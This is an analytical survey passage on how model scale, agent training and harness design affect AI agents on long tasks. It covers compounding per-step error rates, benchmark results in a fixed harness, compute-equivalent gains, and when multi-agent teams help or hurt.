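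## Model scale under a fixed harness

Agent training can improve a model without making it larger. Supporters of scale expect a larger model to do better even in a simple harness, and the benefit could be much greater on long tasks than short tests suggest.

### Small gains over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent completes each one with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to s and solving for n gives the longest task on which the agent still succeeds with probability s:

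H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 points on a one-step test, but it removes nine in ten mistakes and makes the feasible task ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation to argue that slowing progress on short benchmarks can hide fast progress on long tasks.

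Real agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of them, its effective success per step is p + (1 − p)r. At p = 99% and r = 90%, effective success is 99.9%, the same as for a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. A harness that returns test results can raise r, so the formula doesn't show that scale matters more than harness design.

Without such feedback, a stronger model may not correct a larger share of its own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and the strongest of three models corrected 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors.

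### Where independence fails

Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99 steps with probability 99.9% and at one step with probability 10%. Its average step accuracy is 99%, for which the formula gives a 37% chance of completing all 100 steps. The true chance is 9%. *LEAD* (2026) describes this problem in long puzzles, where one step that a model consistently gets wrong makes success almost impossible. A majority vote over several attempts at that step doesn't help, because most of the votes are wrong.

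In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the constant-failure model to METR's tasks. METR measures a task's length by the time people need to complete it. A fixed chance of failure per minute of human work fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling a task's length would square the agent's chance of success. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks. From that figure, the model predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated 80% success on 15-minute tasks.

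Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)ᵏ]

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and k = 1 gives a constant failure rate. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents were around 0.6. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* interprets this to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed. As models improved, k changed little. Newer models mainly had a larger λ, which lowers the failure rate at every point in the task.

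Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a curve can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a success rate of 99% per step and half have 90%. Average success is 63% at 10 steps and 47% at 20. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 63% at 10 steps would imply only 39% at 20. The average falls more slowly because most of the successes at 20 steps are on easy tasks, although the failure rate is constant within every task. When Zhao simulated constant failure rates that varied between tasks, the fitted k was 0.53.

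Zhao also tested directly whether models perform the same step as reliably in a longer task. In all four experiments, which used two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the estimated effect. Step success rates measured on short tasks may therefore overstate reliability on long ones.

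### Larger models on a task with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models carry out a known plan for longer. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them all answer without reasoning first.

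All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Larger models then stayed accurate for more turns, but even Qwen3-32B's chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy per turn had been constant, it would have had to be below 95.5% to produce that result. The model began well above that, so its accuracy must have fallen during the run.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, larger models did better at turn 100, and some with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell even in these large models. A model that has made mistakes becomes more likely to make others, an effect they call self-conditioning.

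Reasoning before each answer solved the problem in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In models that didn't reason, removing earlier turns from the input reduced the problem, so changing the harness can help too.

Reasoning also had a large effect when models had to add many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could add at most six numbers when it answered directly. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could add over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 at 80% accuracy or better, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. The difference between the two DeepSeek models comes from training and the extra computation spent on reasoning, not from size.

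The task is much simpler than real agent work. An agent with a shell could avoid the problem by writing a short script to add the numbers. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA. However, their main measure treats any mistake as final, while many agents can go back and fix mistakes.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed this up by testing Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, on a 400-step ledger. At each step, the model numbered a record, checked whether its code had appeared before, and added two numbers. Its error rate in spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the most distant repeats came late. It never misnumbered a record in 8,000 steps.

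Text added by the harness could upset this balance. Listing the codes already seen reduced the model's errors in spotting repeats but made it lose count in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text had the same effect on the count.

In another test, Serval replaced one record number with a number ten too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When every later message began with the correct count, the model recovered within two steps in all 20. A harness can supply such a reminder only for facts it can track reliably, such as the number of steps taken.

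*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a more optimistic result on a chain of 196 dependent tool calls that compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint. At 99% success per call, the chance of completing the chain would be only 14%. The method compares repeated answers to make the difficult arithmetic reliable, so the result also depends on the harness.

### Successive models in mini-SWE-agent

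A fixed harness also shows how models have improved on real software tasks. SWE-bench announced in July 2025 that mini-SWE-agent had solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified. By September 2026, Vals AI had recorded 97.0% with the same harness. The table shows some of Vals AI's results in per cent, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

| | All tasks | Under 15 minutes | 15–60 minutes | 1–4 hours |
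|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0 | 84 | 65 | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8 | 89 | 72 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 92 | 81 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 97 | 95 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4 | 88 | 75 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0 | 90 | 79 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 98 | 97 | 90 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the pass rate rose by 13 percentage points on the shortest tasks and 72 on those lasting one to four hours. The compounding model predicts larger gains on longer tasks, but those tasks may also contain harder steps, and GPT-5's pass rate on the shortest ones left little room for improvement. Only 42 tasks fall in the one-to-four-hour group.

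Vals AI fixed the harness but not the amount of computation. It mostly kept each provider's default settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 5.9 million tokens per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 0.5 million. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are close to the maximum. The tasks come from public GitHub projects, so models may have seen some of the fixes in training.

DeepSWE, a newer benchmark unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview, also uses mini-SWE-agent for every model. According to Epoch AI, each configuration attempts every task four times, and the tasks are new and unpublished, which reduces the risk that models have trained on the answers. A May 2026 copy of the leaderboard, *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, lists GPT-5.5 at 70%, GPT-5.4 at 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 54%.

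DeepSWE separates models that score almost the same on the older SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above GPT-5.4's 78.2%, but only 10% on DeepSWE. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini was 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 32 points on DeepSWE.

Longer tasks alone wouldn't explain why the gap between the two models is wider on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Verified. If a model's success rate on a task of n steps were pⁿ, where p is its success rate per step, the ratio of the two models' log success rates would be the same for any n. The ratio is about 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 2.5 on DeepSWE. Harder steps or less familiar tasks could explain the difference, though a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also change the ratio.

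### Size and training change together

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the other differences, but the larger models still don't consistently score higher. These pass rates also come from Vals AI's runs in mini-SWE-agent.

| Larger model | Smaller model | Larger model's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 69.0% | GPT-5 Mini, 60.8% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4, 78.2% | GPT-5.4 Nano, 69.8% | 8.4 |
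| Qwen 3.8 Max, 85.6% | Qwen 3.8 27B, 86.0% | −0.4 |
| Inkling, 77.6% | Inkling Small, 82.2% | −4.6 |
| Mistral Large 3, 41.4% | Devstral 2, 62.8% | −21.4 |

Mistral built Devstral 2 for coding agents, while Mistral Large 3 is a general-purpose model. Specialised training is a likely reason for the 21-point difference, but the two models also differ in other ways. Even models with similar names may have had different post-training.

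Progress at a fixed size is easier to interpret. Qwen 3.6 27B solved 70.0% of the tasks and Qwen 3.8 27B solved 86.0%, a gain of 16 points without more parameters. But the gain could come from more pre-training data or more agent training.

Small models trained for agent work can also beat much larger general ones. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B scored 47.8% after reinforcement learning in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT OSS 120B scored 33.6% in Vals AI's runs. But the smaller model was trained in the harness used for the test. OpenAI reported 62.4% for GPT OSS 120B in its own harness, so the model's low score in Vals AI's runs probably reflects a poor fit with the harness as well as limited ability.

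The evidence that size itself matters comes mainly from model series, such as Qwen3 on the running total and the Nemotron models of Fan and colleagues. The Nemotron scores rose from 25.2% at 30 billion parameters to 65.8% at 550 billion. A stricter experiment would train several sizes on the same data, give half of them the same agent training, and run them all in one harness.

Studies that find "the model matters most" have usually shown only that results depend most on which model is used. The wide gaps between models in ShellBench and Agents' Last Exam, for example, don't show how much increasing a model's size would improve its results if its training stayed the same.

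The same uncertainty affects arguments against scale. In June 2026, Guo and colleagues listed SWE-bench among the tasks on which agents still had much room to improve, and asked what could close the gap if scaling alone didn't. Newer models in a minimal harness have almost closed that gap on the Verified subset. But this progress doesn't show that scaling alone was enough, because developers increasingly train planning, tool use and recovery into the weights, as Guo and colleagues also point out.

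### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for harness improvements and scale. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an improved harness, and a model without the improvement would need compute C′ to match it. The compute-equivalent gain is:

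CEG = C′ / C

A value of 5 means that the improvement is worth as much on that benchmark as five times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues based their estimate for an agent harness on LATS, which tries several actions, evaluates the results and searches further from the most promising ones. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had used about ten times as much training compute, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS could make 80 model calls per problem (five options at each of eight levels, with two calls for each option), so it needed much more compute to run.

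For the questions in HotpotQA, they had to extrapolate. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, and LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the gain is:

CEG = 10^(39/15) ≈ 400

This result is very sensitive to the 15-point estimate. If the gap between the two GPT models were 12 points, the same calculation would give about 1,800. Davidson and colleagues call their figure very uncertain, since two models are too few to establish how scores rise with compute.

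These old estimates also don't separate scale from training. OpenAI hadn't published the compute used for either GPT model, and the two may have differed in data and post-training too. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. But many of those techniques change the weights, so that figure doesn't estimate what a harness alone adds. WebGPT, for example, includes fine-tuning on records of people using a browser.

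The unit is undefined when a bare model can't attempt the task. A model without tools can't repair a project through a shell at any size, so no value of C′ would match the agent. The gain can also be high because extra compute barely improves the score, which makes a modest harness improvement look very large. The gain can vary with model size too, as it would for the planning module that helped only the smallest Nemotron model.

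The 2023 estimates are still useful examples of inexpensive changes matching a large increase in training compute on particular tasks, but they can't be used to calculate how much training compute such changes would match in current agents. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent harnesses on the same benchmark instead of comparing an agent with a bare model. The test would need models of several sizes with the same training recipe to measure how much the score rises with training compute in the simpler harness.

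## Whether stronger models need less harness

A model that can do more in a bare harness may gain less from an elaborate one. *Fragments* (2026), a column on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, asks whether models will eventually make harnesses unnecessary but doesn't try to predict the answer. It reports that, for now, attention to the harness cuts token use and makes weaker models useful.

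Let B(M, H) again be the score of model M in harness H. The gain from a full harness H₁ over a basic one H₀ is:

G(M) = B(M, H₁) − B(M, H₀)

The hypothesis is that G(M) falls as models improve. It has to fall as B(M, H₀) approaches 100%, because G(M) can't exceed 100% − B(M, H₀). The hypothesis doesn't cover how well a model tolerates a full harness that suits it poorly, so a strong model might need little harness and still do badly in the wrong one.

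### Evidence for a decline

Ramp, a company that sells finance software, ran coding models in their vendors' own harnesses and in a generic harness with only a Bash shell. micjm's blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) compares 13 of these models by their scores on an intelligence index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The table shows the pass rates, in per cent, of the three models that lost most in the generic harness and the three that lost least.

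| | Intelligence index | Vendor's harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |

Across all 13 models, a higher index tended to go with a smaller loss. The index explains 30% of the variation, with p = 0.051, but that p-value overstates the evidence because micjm noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart before testing it. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index but very different losses. The vendor may also matter, since two of the three largest losses were in OpenAI models and two of the three smallest were in Anthropic models. Ramp has a commercial interest in attracting attention, but no obvious interest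 in which models lose most. Fable 5.2 scored only about 73%, so its small loss isn't a result of scores near 100%.

Naresh Jain ran a smaller but more detailed test, also published on Fowler's website. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent called Foma, reports the results. Jain had two models build the same online ordering service, ten times with an extra harness around the coding agent and ten times without it. The harness supplied machine-readable specifications of the service's interfaces, with worked examples, and instructions for checking the code against them. An attempt succeeded only if the finished service passed all 178 hidden tests.

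GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all ten attempts both with and without the harness, but the harness raised its token use 10.5-fold and its cost per attempt from $0.41 to $2.68. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded three times without the harness and ten times with it. With the harness, Luna cost about $0.27 per success, a third less than Sol without it.

Ten runs are enough to show that the harness helped Luna on this task. If it had made no difference, a split as uneven as three successes against ten would occur only about 0.3% of the time. Sol may still have had room to improve, because an agent with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten runs about 5% of the time.

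The size of Luna's gain also depends on the scoring. Its failed attempts still passed 94.8% of the functional checks, with mistakes such as a wrong response to a timed-out order or a misnamed setting. The harness therefore raised the share of checks passed by about 4 points, but the rate of complete successes by 70 points.

A later version of Harness-Bench, which tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, shows a similar contrast. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Part of this correlation arises because one very low score lowers a model's average and widens its spread. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Ranking the models by median score, which reduces the influence of such cases, weakens the correlation to −0.60. With only ten models, the weaker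 correlation could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, and its scores across the seven harnesses had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points. But the share of tasks on which it received full credit varied by 9.1 points. A strong model may get most of a task right in any harness, while the harness still affects whether it gets the last details right.

### Evidence against a simple decline

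*It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested whether stronger models need less structure by giving six models three kinds of prompt. The light prompt stated the model's role and the task. The balanced prompt added a four-step procedure and a list of files the model could change. The strict prompt had six stages, explicit success criteria and rules for verification. Each model attempted 24 small office and coding tasks once with each prompt, for 432 runs. The table gives the pass rates in per cent.

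| | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning | 87.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 4 e2B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.7 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 4.2 |

Cho concludes that sensitivity to the harness doesn't steadily rise or fall as models get stronger. The clearest evidence comes from the weak models. The balanced prompt helped Qwen3.5 2B greatly, but the strict one barely helped it, and neither made Llama reliable.

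Cho's evidence that a strong model does best with a strict harness is much weaker, because Qwen3.5-122B solved 22 tasks with the strict prompt and 21 with the light one. The 95% interval for a score of 58.3% runs from 37% to 78%, so only the largest gaps between scores are good evidence of a real difference.

Gemini's drop is large, but all 18 of its failures with the longer prompts were format violations. It still succeeded on every file edit and repair. Cho suggests that instructions to plan, check and report led Gemini to write explanations where the task required bare JSON. Software that extracted the JSON from the reply might have recovered many of those answers. The models received every file in the prompt and wrote their edits as marked text, so the study tests instructions more than tools or context management.

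In Li, Liu and colleagues' *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a strong model was the most sensitive to the choice of harness. The benchmark has 67 multilingual workplace tasks, scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code, the best result for any combination of model and harness, but only 0.698 in Codex. GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four harnesses.

Those figures are from each pairing's best overall run out of three. When Li and colleagues instead took the best of three attempts at each task, the gap for Opus between Claude Code and Codex narrowed to 14.1 points. Opus could therefore do some of the work in Codex, but less consistently. All four harnesses are full products, and the largest gap came from running Anthropic's model in OpenAI's harness. PolyWorkBench is evidence that a strong model can do worse in an unsuitable harness, but it doesn't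 test how well Opus would do in a basic harness.

The choice of harness doesn't always make much difference to weaker models either. The Belgian research centre imec ran Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex, Claude Code and Pi, and every pairing solved between 28 and 33 of 64 tasks.

### When a team of agents helps

A harness can divide a task among several agents that run the same model. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested when such a team beats one agent. An earlier preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes the work at greater length.

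The experiment compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and reviews the results.
- A decentralised team debates as equals.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets agents message one another directly.

Kim and colleagues tested five structures, each with nine models on four benchmarks and eight models on two others, for a total of 260 configurations. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout and gave every structure an average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A team's messages therefore used up tokens that a single agent could use on the task. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over models.

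| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7, decentralised | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 35.0, independent | +0.6 |
| Finance Agent | 34.9 | 63.1, centralised | +28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 51.1, hybrid | −1.1 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6, hybrid | −22.2 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4, decentralised | +3.5 |

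The financial tasks can be divided, because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. Crafting an item in PlanCraft means looking up the recipe, moving the materials and then crafting the item, with each step depending on the one before. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which used up the budget without helping.

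#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues derive a threshold from a regression on all 260 configurations. Let P be the single agent's score and A the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Leaving other terms aside, the number of agents contributes:

0.040A − 0.236PA = (0.040 − 0.236P)A

Adding agents helps when P is below 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17 and hurts above it. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a single-agent success rate of about 45%. The conversion is rough, because the threshold should be slightly above the mean, and the benchmark averages imply a mean of about 46%. The 95% interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the mean to 0.66 above it.

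The interaction between P and A, which defines the threshold, was no longer significant after Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark. They cite the single agent's score, which remained significant, as support for the threshold, but that term only means that teams do better on tasks where one agent also does better.

On held-out configurations, the regression explains 37.3% of the variation in performance. A version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the added measures of coordination hardly improve the prediction. The regression is more useful for choosing among the five structures, since it identifies the best one in 87% of held-out configurations.

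The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 validation cases (94%), each pairing a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Each case had only 20 tasks, so individual scores have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Both benchmarks also contributed to the final regression, so this wasn't a test on entirely new data. Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

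#### Gains that shrink by construction

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out another problem. The gain from a team equals its score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent happens to do badly, its score is too low and the gain is too high. Comparing the two will therefore show a decline even if the team helps weak and strong models equally. Provided the errors are independent, the measured slope approaches:

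λβ − (1 − λ)

Here β is the true slope and λ is the share of variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences. With 20 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about 11 points from chance alone. If true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, λ is 0.76. The team's advantage would then appear to fall by 2.4 points for every 10-point rise in the single agent's score, even if β were zero. The analysis of Ramp's data avoids this problem by using an index from separate tests.

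Yang and Shi also simulated a validation with 16 pairings and 20 tasks each. The rule was right in 74% of cases on average when there was a real decline of 3 points per 10, and in 60% when there was no decline. The reported 94% is therefore higher than such a small experiment would normally produce, even if the rule is correct.

They then tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations, using six models. A team made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and task type that passed their basic checks, and about equally well in the other. In the two pairings where the single agent scored well below 45%, the rule predicted that the team would do better, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

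That team had a serious design flaw, because its orchestrator couldn't see the tool descriptions. When the orchestrator ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried it out exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. The losses are therefore strong evidence against this team design but weaker evidence about better ones. The results also leave open whether the benefit declines as models get stronger, because the estimated slope of −0.41 has a 95% interval from −1.51 to 0.68, which includes zero.

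#### Corrections and new mistakes

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple reason why discussion might help weak agents and hurt strong ones. Suppose each agent is right with probability p. A round of discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability r and misleads a right one with probability h. Average accuracy changes by:

(1 − p)r − ph

Discussion lowers accuracy when agents' initial accuracy p exceeds r/(r + h), where r is the share of wrong answers that discussion corrects and h is the share of right answers it makes wrong. If r is 30% and h is 10%, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% gain 6 points, while agents that start at 90% lose 6 because most of their answers are already right.

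However, the threshold isn't fixed. A better model may also be better at recognising a good argument, which would raise r, lower h and move the threshold up. A single figure such as 45% is therefore unlikely to hold for all models and tasks.

Some gains from using several agents come from making several attempts rather than from discussion. In question-answering results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. Debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%, but a simple vote on their answers before the debate reached 74.7%.

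### Which parts keep their value

The formula for discussion also applies to any other part of a harness, if p is the pass rate without that part, r is the share of failures it fixes and h is the share of successes it turns into failures. As a model improves, the part has fewer failures to fix. Whether r also falls depends on what the part does.

A harness component that supplies a missing skill becomes less useful once the model has that skill, because the remaining failures have other causes. In the ablations by Fan and colleagues, a planning module kept a weak model working but mainly saved money for strong ones. The small losses of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in Ramp's data fit this explanation, but Ramp compared whole harnesses, so the comparison can't show which skills mattered.

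A harness part that removes a limit can remain useful however skilled the model is, because a model can't use text that never reaches it. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning. Anthropic used structured files to pass context between sessions in long coding projects. Such parts become less useful when the limit changes, for example when a model accepts a longer input.

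Information is harder to classify. *The Answer to the Harness Question* (2026) argues that a harness should tell the model what the user wants and let the model decide how to achieve it. Even a capable model can't know a company's private preferences unless someone states them, but a stronger model may need less help to find or apply information it already has access to. GPT-6 Sol built Jain's service correctly from the written brief alone, so the formal specifications added nothing measurable. Luna may have needed the specifications, the checking instructions or both.

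The term ph helps explain why a strong model can be very sensitive to a poor harness: it has more successes to lose. Gemini lost 37.5 points with the balanced prompt, while Llama could have lost at most 16.7 because it started at 16.7%. A strong model may therefore need less help from its harness and still lose more from a bad one. This may have happened to Opus 4.8 in Codex.

A harness part that prevents half of the failures raises a 96% pass rate by only 2 points. A useful part can therefore look worthless on an easy benchmark, particularly if the experiment has too few runs to detect rare failures. Developers also tend to give better models harder work, where the pass rate is lower again and the harness has more failures to fix.
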